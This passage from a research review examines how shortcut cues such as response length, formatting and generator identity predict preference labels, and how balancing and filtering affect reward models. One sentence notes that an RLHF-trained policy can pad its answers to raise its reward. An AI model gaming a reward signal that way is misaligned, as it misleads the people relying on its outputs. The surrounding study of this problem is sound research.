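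| Benchmark | Generators | Identity only | VideoReward | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The rule is fitted to each benchmark's own labels, an advantage the reward models may lack, especially on VBench-2.0. Even so, a reward model could score well on any of the three benchmarks by recognising good generators, even if it couldn't judge a particular clip.

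Li and colleagues show the difference with pairs that don't depend on which generator made the clip. In one test, both clips contain the same frames, but one has them in the wrong order. People picked the intact clip every time, while VideoReward, the best of the nine reward models, picked it 60.8% of the time. On GenAI-Bench, by contrast, the nine models rank in exactly the same order as on a test that only measures whether they prefer a strong generator's clips to a weaker one's. A good GenAI-Bench result therefore mostly reflects the ability to tell strong generators from weak ones.

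A reward model that has learned which generators win could also misjudge new ones. Of the four generators in VBench-2.0, VideoReward rated the two from its training data higher than people did and the two unfamiliar ones lower. CogVideo, for example, won 28% of its comparisons according to people but 41% according to VideoReward, close to its 45% win rate in the training data. With only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

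For text, the largest source is Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed votes on models whose versions never changed. The higher-rated model won 66.7% of 646,299 votes that named a winner. The analysis left out pairs of models with nearly equal ratings, so the figure for all pairs would be lower.

Knowing which model wrote each response is far from enough to explain the rest of the votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate, from the prompt alone, how strong each chatbot will be on it. On 41,507 votes involving 34 popular models, the improvement in predictions from adding the prompt was several times the improvement of identity alone over a coin flip. A chatbot that writes good code may write dull poems, and a single rating averages over both.

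A single rating per model also misses how particular models compare with each other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry ratings predict. They suggest that when two answers are nearly alike, voters base their choice on the few details that differ. An identity baseline should therefore use each pair of models' head-to-head record, as Li and colleagues did, wherever there are enough comparisons to estimate it.

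Taking both responses from the same model makes the model's identity useless as a cue. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, uses GPT-4o for both responses in most of its pairs, although an uncensored model wrote the harmful responses in its safety section. The instructions that produced the worse response can still leave traces in the text, but when the instructions don't differ, there is little to detect. When Sun and colleagues had one model write with different random-sampling settings, their classifier could identify which of two settings produced a response at most 59.6% of the time.

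## What does a high or a low baseline score prove?

A high baseline score proves that a cue predicts the labels in one dataset. It doesn't prove that a model trained on the data uses the cue, or that using it would be a mistake. Suppose the length heuristic is right on 60% of pairs. A reward model trained on them might score responses by length, or it might score them by content and favour long answers only when they contain more. Even if it scores by length, that may be what the raters wanted. Testing the model can show whether it uses length, but whether it should depends on what the labels are for. A low score proves even less, because the classifier may have lacked the one piece of information that makes the cue useful.

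### Models that could ignore half the input

A hypothesis-only classifier's high score on SNLI doesn't show that models given both sentences ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with the language model RoBERTa, which scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They took 300 test examples that a simple classifier had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, keeping the hypothesis the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts the girl in a green field, but follows from one that puts her in the Sahara.

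A model that ignored the premise would repeat its earlier answer, which would now be wrong. The full model averaged about 73% on the rewritten examples. It did worst, at 42%, when the new premise turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailed one, so cues in the hypothesis may still have misled it there. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring context, but doesn't show that it is.

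Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test to run it on ten datasets. They replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random, much like the prompt swaps for reward models described earlier. They then counted how often the model changed its answer. An unrelated premise should nearly always make the label neutral, so they used only examples that the model had not already labelled neutral.

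On MultiNLI, the best hypothesis-only classifier scored 61.7%, against 35.4% for the most common label, and full models changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time. On three reading comprehension datasets, partial-input classifiers beat the most common label by even more, 32 to 71 points, yet full models changed their answer over 95% of the time. When the baseline's lead was below ten points, models nearly always passed the test. So a weak baseline was mildly reassuring, but a strong one was little help in predicting what the full model did.

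Accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the premise either. GPT-3 changed its MultiNLI answers in response to a random premise 92.9% of the time with no worked examples in its prompt and 62.0% of the time with three sets of them, although the examples made it more accurate. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass this test without reading carefully. A model that only checks how many words the two texts share would also detect that a random premise doesn't fit.

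### How a low score can hide a perfect cue

Feng and colleagues constructed a dataset that defeats every partial-input baseline. They put one code word in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two together determine the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
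| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, a premise-only or hypothesis-only classifier can't exceed 33% accuracy, while a model that sees both words can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

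Something similar happens in real data. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues' BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain of 4.5 points, or 15% of the 29.9 points it had missed. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The classifier wrongly chose entailment from the hypothesis alone but chose contradiction with the extra word, because training captions that mention cameras tend to describe people smiling at them.

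Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a human reader. That label is debatable, since people usually smile for photographs, but using the noun this way doesn't count as reading the premise.

Suppose half the prompts in a preference dataset ask for help with code and half ask for personal advice. In each pair, exactly one response uses bullet points, and that response always wins on coding prompts and always loses on personal ones.

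| The classifier sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which response has bullet points | 50% |
| The topic of the prompt | 50% |
| Both | 100% |

An auditor who tested only style would report that formatting doesn't matter in a dataset where it determines every label. Running a separate baseline for each topic would fix this, as it would for the headers on coding and mathematics prompts.

The baseline's score also depends on the mix of topics. If 70% of the prompts were about code, the style baseline would score 70%, even though bullet points would be exactly as decisive within each topic as before.

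### Editing one cue at a time

The direct way to find out whether a reward model uses a cue is to change only that cue and see whether the score changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An *invariance test* changes something that should be irrelevant, and the prediction should stay the same. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that alters the correct label, and the prediction should change too. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises are a sensitivity test. Adding bullet points to a response is an invariance test only if you have already decided that bullet points shouldn't matter.

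*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* avoids making that decision in advance. A language model rewrites a response to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length roughly equal. The researchers record how often a preference model favours the rewritten version, which they call the *skew rate*, and collect human judgements on 100 of the rewritten pairs for each feature. They count it against the model when its choices differ from people's, so a high skew rate isn't a fault if people prefer the rewritten version just as often.

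When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it rarely changes only that feature. *RATE* (2024) illustrates this with an irrelevant feature, whether a text starts with a vowel. The original text started with a vowel, contained typing errors and got a reward of −7.6. The model rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. When the model rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect, because the errors are corrected in both, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the vowel.

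With this correction, *RATE* found that apparent length bias in reward models may come mainly from naive comparisons. The correlations between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues measured still stand, but they are weaker evidence that length itself raises the reward, since a model can give long answers high scores because of what they contain.

The largest test of this type covers 26 reward models. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, edited chat examples from RM-Bench in ten ways and measured each model's confidence in the correct choice before and after. Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins. For each pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the confidence before the edit minus the confidence after it. The effect size is

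$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta_i}.$$

If confidence falls by 0.03 on average and the falls have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.3. A permutation test checks whether the fall could be due to chance. It randomly flips the sign of each $\Delta_i$ many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

| Edit | Models with a significant fall in confidence, out of 26 |
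|---|---|
| Responses: translation | 22 |
| Responses: synonyms | 20 |
| Responses: translation, with added length and Markdown | 11 |
| Responses: Markdown structure | 9 |
| Responses: added length | 4 |
| Prompt: a meaningless web link at the end | 13 |
| Prompt: a meaningless username at the end | 12 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 |
| Prompt: extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt: quotation marks and other emphasis | 2 |

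Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models rely more on matching words than on meaning. The synonym results fit that explanation. The translation results are harder to interpret, because a model may be worse at the other language.

Reward models may still favour long answers despite the low number for added length. If an edit lengthens both responses by the same amount, a fixed bonus per word cancels out, so a model can pass the test and still pick the longer of two answers every time. The test also detects only falls in confidence. One Skywork model's confidence rose after the responses gained length and Markdown, with effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49, larger in magnitude than many of the falls that count as failures.

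Zang and colleagues also checked whether these weaknesses carry over to policies. They picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on data with the same sorts of edits. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. When the reward model was riskier, the policy trained on edited data tended to do worse relative to the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.881). Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely, so the correlation is probably weaker across ordinary reward models.

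### Should a single feature ever predict the label?

None of these tests can show whether a model *should* use a cue. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, so the analyst has to decide.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a rule that would remove the need for judgement. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader wouldn't decide from that word alone, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. If the word predicts the label in a dataset, the dataset partly tests how often people use "amazing" sincerely, and a model can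 do well on it without understanding how words combine.

They model the people who create a dataset as starting from balanced examples and throwing some away. If a collector discards negative reviews containing "amazing" with probability $r$, the share of positive reviews among those that remain with the word is $1/(2-r)$. With $r$ at 0.5, that is 67%. Collecting more data the same way never brings the share back to 50%, and it makes the imbalance easier to detect. Their test for a feature that appears in $n$ examples, when there are two equally common labels, is

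$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of those examples with a given label. By this test, a length heuristic that is right on 52% of 10,000 pairs has a $z$ of 4 and counts as an artifact, although it would hardly help anyone predict a preference.

Three replies appeared in 2022. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the rule treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link between "pizza" and positive reviews would also break if the reviewers disliked pizza, while the link with "amazing" would break only if the word changed its meaning. Conversely, if writers negated exactly half of their adjectives,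 "delicious" would predict nothing, yet it would still affect the sentiment of every sentence it appeared in. Eisenstein concludes that you can't identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the subject.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this into two questions. If you changed the feature, how likely is the label to change? If you added the feature to an example with a different label, how likely is that label to change to match? A film director's name scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on the first and low on the second. A model has to use it, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

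This makes robustness harder to test, because a model's answer *should* change when you remove "not". You can instead collect examples that contain the cue but have the opposite label, but then the result depends on where they come from. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on pairs in which the premise and hypothesis share most of their words but the hypothesis doesn't follow. It got 93.6% of such pairs right when they came from MultiNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set that uses grammar rarely seen in MultiNLI. Preference pairs whose label conflicts with the cue may likewise be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue.

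Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, agree that single words can mislead models but argue that removing the words' correlations with labels would be neither sufficient nor desirable. In their example of four training phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data satisfy Gardner and colleagues' rule. A model can still memorise "very good" as positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn from these examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think models need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because most text leaves its context unstated.

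The rule fits preference data worse than it fits sentiment or inference. A response that insults the user, or gives the boiling point of water as 50°C, is worse than a polite and accurate one for almost any prompt. Rudeness would carry no information about the label only if rude responses won half the time. Pitis and colleagues' reversed pairs show that you can build a test set in which the preferred response depends entirely on context, but a reward model trained only on such data would get no signal that rudeness is usually bad.

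A cue can be legitimate for predicting the labels in a dataset and still be unsafe to reward. Gardner and colleagues concede that using the word "amazing" is helpful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately. You could defend using length in a reward model the same way, since it predicts what people choose fairly well. But people don't rewrite film reviews to raise a classifier's score, whereas a policy trained with RLHF can pad its answers to raise its reward.

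### Do raters want longer answers?

If people knowingly prefer longer answers, a reward model that favours length is partly working as intended. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* offers the best evidence on this so far. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a 100-point scale.

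Among first responses to the same prompt, an answer longer by one standard deviation got 5.6 more points, with the generating model and the other measured features held constant. Relevance to the prompt went with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and language typical of refusals with 2.1 fewer. People also described longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. That could mean that long answers contained more facts, or that length made them look well informed. The study didn't independently check the facts, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

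Participants' written comments suggest that the preference for length is partly deliberate. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when rating other conversations, including later ones, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. At least 24% of participants asked for more length or detail at some point, and at least 7% asked for less. These figures are minimums because the search rules missed most indirect requests.

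How people ranked the seven qualities in the survey didn't detectably predict how much they rewarded long answers. People who cared more about a quality also didn't reliably give higher ratings to responses with more of the textual feature meant to measure it, such as numbers and names for factuality. But they did favour models that *other* participants saw as strong on that quality. The surveyed priorities therefore did show up in ratings, and the results for textual features may be weak mainly because the features measure the qualities poorly.

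A length effect in human labels may combine a real preference for detail, a habit of treating length as a sign of knowledge, and cases where the longer answer is better. A length-only baseline measures only their combined effect. It also averages over people who disagree, so a reward model that learns the average will give some users longer answers than they want.

### Do the labels record preferences at all?

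Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt. They argue that some ratings don't reflect any preference, and they sort responses from raters into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes**: the rater has no opinion but has to answer.
- **Constructed preferences**: the rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out.
- **Measurement artifacts**: the rater misreads the task or the question is faulty.
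- **Genuine preferences**: the rater has a real view, though it may not be firm.

In PRISM, one person saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the model, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 cases in which a person rated nearly identical material twice, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%). Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as genuine.

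Those 44 cases don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends heavily on the content. An unstable rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude, while an unstable rating of a political answer usually counts as a constructed preference. Some of the differences may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants rated up to four responses side by side, so the same greeting could deserve a high rating next to poor responses and a low one next to better ones. Someone whose ratings vary for that reason could still choose consistently between any two responses.

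In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency biases the results as well as adding noise. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent, which could account for some of the difference. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

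Random labels would pull a baseline's accuracy toward 50%. Suppose 30% of labels are coin flips and the length heuristic is right on 65% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 50% = 60.5%, so the noise hides part of the effect of length. Noise alone can't push the heuristic above 50%. But if raters with no opinion tend to pick the longer answer, length will predict labels best on the pairs where raters have no opinion, and the baseline will overstate how much people value length.

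An auditor could test whether raters use length only as a tie-breaker by showing them some pairs twice, in a different order and several days apart. The auditor would then measure how well length predicts the choices that stayed the same and, separately, the choices that changed. If length predicts only the unstable choices, it is probably a tie-breaker. If it also predicts the stable ones, the raters may really want longer answers, although someone who always picks the longer answer to save time would be just as consistent.

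## How far do filtering and rebalancing remove the shortcuts?

Rebalancing can make length no better than chance at predicting the preferred response in the training data, but the reward model often loses accuracy, and other cues remain. Filters that remove supposedly bad pairs without targeting a cue may strengthen a shortcut. Most of the evidence concerns length, so it is less clear how well these repairs work on formatting, wording or generator identity.

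### Length balancing, step by step

Singhal and colleagues balance a dataset in three steps:

1. Work out how many tokens longer the longer response is in each pair, and sort the pairs into bins ten tokens wide.
2. In each bin, count the pairs that the longer response won and the pairs that the shorter response won.
3. Drop pairs at random from the larger group until the two groups are equal.

Suppose the longer response wins 300 pairs in one bin and the shorter response wins 200. Balancing drops 100 of the 300, which lowers the length heuristic's accuracy in that bin from 60% to 50%. The bins are necessary because length can still predict the label in a dataset that is balanced overall. If the longer response usually wins when the length difference is large and usually loses when it is small, a model can learn both patterns.

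Balancing removes as many pairs from each bin as the difference in size between its two groups. If the length heuristic is right on a share $p$ of the dataset, balancing therefore removes at least a share $2p - 1$ of the pairs. This minimum is about 11% for WebGPT, 19% for Stack and 26% for RLCD, and the loss is larger if shorter responses win more often than longer ones in some bins. For the constructed labels in JudgmentBench, where the longer output wins 99.3% of the time, balancing would leave at most 1.4% of the pairs.

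Balancing one cue doesn't balance the others. Suppose every pair has one response from model A and one from model B. A's response is longer in 80% of pairs, and A wins 70% of the time whether or not it is longer. Picking the longer response is then right on 62% of pairs. Balancing the dataset on length brings this down to 50%, but A still wins about 64% of the remaining pairs, so generator identity still predicts the winner.

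### What balancing did to reward models and policies

The table shows the accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' reward models on held-out pairs, with the correlation between length and reward in brackets. The last two rows show other repairs, described below.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Length-balanced | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
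| Random pairing added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |

Balancing worked best on Stack, where the correlation almost disappeared and the reward model remained well above chance. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. With about 1,600 test pairs, the 95% interval for that accuracy is roughly 50% to 55%.

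On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, possibly because the reward model learned to recognise the kind of answer a model writes when told to be unhelpful. If such answers also tend to be short among the new responses used to measure the correlation, reward will still correlate with length even though length didn't predict the label in training.

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models. The next table shows each policy's win rate against the policy from the original data, according to AlpacaFarm's simulated raters. Average length in tokens is in brackets.

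| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Original data | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Length-balanced | not reported | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Random pairing added | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The balanced policy's answers were shorter than the starting model's and still won 57% of comparisons, so a preference for length among the simulated raters can't explain the win. On RLCD, balancing shortened the answers slightly but made them lose more often.

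*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the WebGPT experiment with a different 7-billion-parameter model, Vicuna. The correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.11, but accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%, so balancing WebGPT doesn't always reduce accuracy to near chance. The policy trained on the balanced data did badly, though. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model and 261 for the policy trained on the original data. GPT-4o preferred the balanced-data policy's answers 25% of the time and the original-data policy's 45% of the time, with the rest tied.

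### Why balancing can penalise length

In two of the three experiments that report a balanced policy, that policy gave shorter answers than the starting model. Balancing can cause this if the longer responses had been preferred for good reasons.

If the raters ignored length in the bin with 300 and 200 pairs, the longer response won 60% of the time only because it usually contained more useful information. When both responses were equally informative, each won half the time. Balancing keeps all the pairs that the shorter response won but only two thirds of those that the longer one won, so the longer response now wins 40% of the pairs in which both are equally informative.

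In the Bradley-Terry formula, balancing subtracts the same amount from the longer response's lead in every pair in the bin, whatever the responses contain:

$$\ln\frac{300}{200} \approx 0.41$$

This subtraction would roughly cancel any bonus raters had been giving for length itself, but if they had been rewarding content, it would penalize length. The length heuristic scores 50% on the balanced data either way, so we can't tell from its score which happened. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack fit a length penalty, but neither team tested this explanation.

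### Why accuracy can fall when the repair works

The test set usually keeps the imbalance that the builder removed from the training set. Favouring length helps a reward model on every test pair that the longer response won, and a model trained on the corrected data lacks this advantage.

Bu and colleagues split their test pairs into *length-sensitive* and *length-neutral* ones by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The names are a little misleading, because the reward model trained on the original data got only 35.8% of the length-neutral pairs right, much worse than guessing. These pairs therefore behave like a conflicting slice for length. The last column of this table weights the two groups equally.

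| Training data | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral | All test pairs | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.6% | 35.8% | 62.2% | 58.2% |
| Length-balanced | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.1% | 59.2% |

The model trained on the original data is more accurate on the full test set only because most of the test pairs are length-sensitive. When length-sensitive pairs and the rest are given equal weight, the model trained on the balanced data is one point more accurate. That lead is too small to mean much, but it shows that the three-point fall in overall accuracy is not evidence that the model became worse at judging content. Zhao and colleagues make the same argument about their own method.

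Bu and colleagues argue instead that accuracy falls because people really do want longer answers to some questions, such as requests for a simple explanation of a topic, and balancing removes this legitimate preference along with the bias. The two explanations can both be true. A developer can partly separate them by reporting accuracy on pairs won by the longer response, accuracy on pairs won by the shorter one, and the average of the two. If the average falls, the repair has probably removed useful information or too much training data.

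### Adding mismatched pairs and dropping easy ones

*Random pairing* adds data instead of removing it. It relabels a prompt's rejected response as chosen and pairs it with a chosen response from an unrelated prompt, which is relabeled as rejected. In the wine-stain example, the 110-word answer B would become the chosen response and a good answer about income tax the rejected one. Singhal and colleagues added 25% more pairs this way.

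The correlation between length and reward fell on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. Singhal and colleagues hadn't designed the method to target length. Their plots show that the reward model got the added pairs right with high confidence, so the pairs may have given it an easy pattern other than length to learn. The method also rebalances the data slightly. If chosen responses tend to be longer, the added pairs will tend to have a longer response labelled as rejected. But if the longer response won 60% of the original pairs and 45% of the added ones, it would still win 57% overall, so rebalancing can't be the main reason the correlation fell.

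The added pairs teach whether an answer belongs to its prompt. This is useful but may not help much in RLHF, where nearly all of the policy's answers are on topic. The policies improved inconsistently. On WebGPT, answers were 40% shorter than with the original data and about as good. On Stack, they were better but no shorter. On RLCD, they were longer and worse, even though the correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43. A lower correlation on a fixed set of responses therefore doesn't guarantee shorter answers after training.

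Kim, Oh and Lee also add pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, but they generate theirs to separate content quality from verbosity. This targets length more directly than random pairing does.

The retraining on low-confidence pairs described earlier, which Singhal and colleagues call *confidence-based truncation*, removed about half of each dataset and helped much less than balancing. The correlation fell substantially only on Stack, accuracy fell on all three datasets, and no resulting policy beat the one from the original data. There was no comparison that removed a random half, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from having less data.

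Removing easy pairs can also backfire. When Singhal and colleagues removed them from RLCD, the reward model's confidence in the remaining pairs began to resemble its confidence on WebGPT, where reward depended most on length. They suggest that losing the easiest pattern made the model more brittle.

### Filtering by length ratio or by usable information

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler filter on SHP, dropping every pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, which would include the wine-stain pair. This cut the data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. After DPO on the filtered data, a Mistral 7B model wrote answers averaging 56.6 words instead of 108.8, while its accuracy at ranking test pairs fell by only 0.11%.

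This is an impressive reduction in length with almost no loss of accuracy, but the filter doesn't balance the remaining pairs. The longer response may still win most of them, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a new length test. The filter also discards pairs in which a much shorter response won, which are the clearest evidence against the length heuristic. This filter had no random-removal control either, so some of the shortening could come from training on fewer pairs.

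Their other filter removes pairs with negative pointwise information, meaning that the text made T5 less likely to predict the label. In the next table, reward accuracy is how often the DPO score ranks the chosen response higher. Preference accuracy is how often the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

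| Dataset | Filter | Pairs | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | None | 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | Negative information removed | 35,000 | 73.53% | 64.63% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | Random removal | 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| UltraFeedback | Negative information removed | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |

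On the harmlessness data, the filter worked better than random removal or no filtering. On UltraFeedback, accuracy barely changed with 44% fewer pairs, so the filter mostly saved computation. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five separate slices of UltraFeedback, the pairs with the least information were the least useful, and those in the middle or just above it were the most useful.

This filter keeps pairs that are easy to learn, whatever makes them easy. In the earlier worked example, the longer response won 590 of 1,000 pairs, and a length-only classifier had negative information on the other 410. Removing those 410 would raise the length heuristic's accuracy from 59% to 100%. The effect would be much weaker in practice because T5 sees the full text, but any pair it got wrong by relying on length is a candidate for removal. Higher accuracy on an unfiltered test set can't rule this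 out, because length helps there too.

Zhang and colleagues propose the opposite filter for unwanted cues, which removes the pairs that the cue predicts *well*. This filter also needs a limit, because removing all 590 pairs that length predicts correctly in the same example would leave a dataset in which the shorter response always wins. They also point out that averaging the old values over the remaining pairs doesn't give the amount of information in the filtered data. To measure that, the builder has to train a new classifier on the filtered data.

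### Adversarial filtering

*Adversarial filtering* uses a classifier to find easy examples without anyone naming a cue. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes the best-known version, AFLite. Applied to preference pairs, it would work like this:

1. Convert each pair into a list of numbers using a language model.
2. Draw many random subsets, train a weak classifier on each, and use it to predict the labels of the pairs left out.
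3. Remove the pairs that the classifiers get right most often, up to a set limit.
4. Repeat until few easy pairs remain.

Suppose the classifiers see only which response is longer, the longer response won 590 pairs and lost 410, and each round can remove at most 90 pairs. Two rounds would leave 410 of each. Longer responses would then win more often in some random subsets and shorter ones in others, so no pair would be consistently easy and the process would stop. If the limit were 590, the first round would remove every pair that the longer response won, and the shorter response would win every remaining pair, so length would still predict the winner perfectly.

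With richer inputs, the result depends on the classifier. AFLite can leave a cue untouched if the weak classifier can't detect it, even though a larger model might learn it easily. It also removes pairs that are easy for good reasons, such as those in which one response insults the user, and tends to keep mislabelled pairs because they look hard.

The 2021 study adapted AFLite to test sets by applying the same classifiers and removal rule to test examples that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. Such test sets may be unfair, a concern stated in the study's title. A model that resembles the one used for filtering could score badly because the filter removed examples that suit that model's particular strengths.

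A limited literature search found no study that used AFLite on preference pairs. Singhal and colleagues' truncation is similar, since it also drops pairs that are easy for a trained model, and its poor results aren't encouraging for AFLite.

### Comparing methods for cleaning preference data

Most tools for cleaning preference data look for wrong labels instead of shortcuts. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 of them on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions, then scored the models' answers with a reward model that hadn't been used for cleaning. The table shows average scores for some of the methods.

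| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six reward models vote, remove disputed pairs | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six reward models vote, reverse disputed labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o judges, remove disputed pairs | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

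Removing pairs whose labels a majority of the six reward models disagreed with gave the highest score on every dataset. Reversing those labels instead was usually worse, and sometimes far worse. Yeh and Li examined 50 disputed HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting or a vague question. Reversing the label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the disputed labels were correct.

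The results also suggest that removing data doesn't have to make DPO perform worse. Training on just 6,000 prompts gave better results than training on all of HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of pairs, but their results support this only weakly. They tried four removal rates with two methods on four datasets, and the rate with the highest average score fell in that range for three of the eight combinations of method and dataset.

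None of these scores measures how filtering affected the shortcuts. Reward models often favour long answers, so a vote among them may remove too many pairs that the shorter response rightly won. Suppose the longer response won 590 of 1,000 pairs, and the vote removes 10% of those but 30% of the other 410. The filter deletes only 18% of the data, but the accuracy of always picking the longer response rises from 59% to 65%. If the reward model used for testing also favours length, the result will look like an improvement.

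One solution is to reduce the filter's length bias before using it. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) selects pairs using reward models trained on length-balanced data with an additional length penalty. Selection can also shift length unintentionally. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected a tenth of the Skywork preference data for difficulty, and the selected responses were much longer than those in the dataset as a whole.

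### Preventing the cue during collection

A builder who is still collecting data has more options, such as using more generators. In experiments by Curci and colleagues, this usually improved on fixed pairs but never matched the original data with an AI judge.

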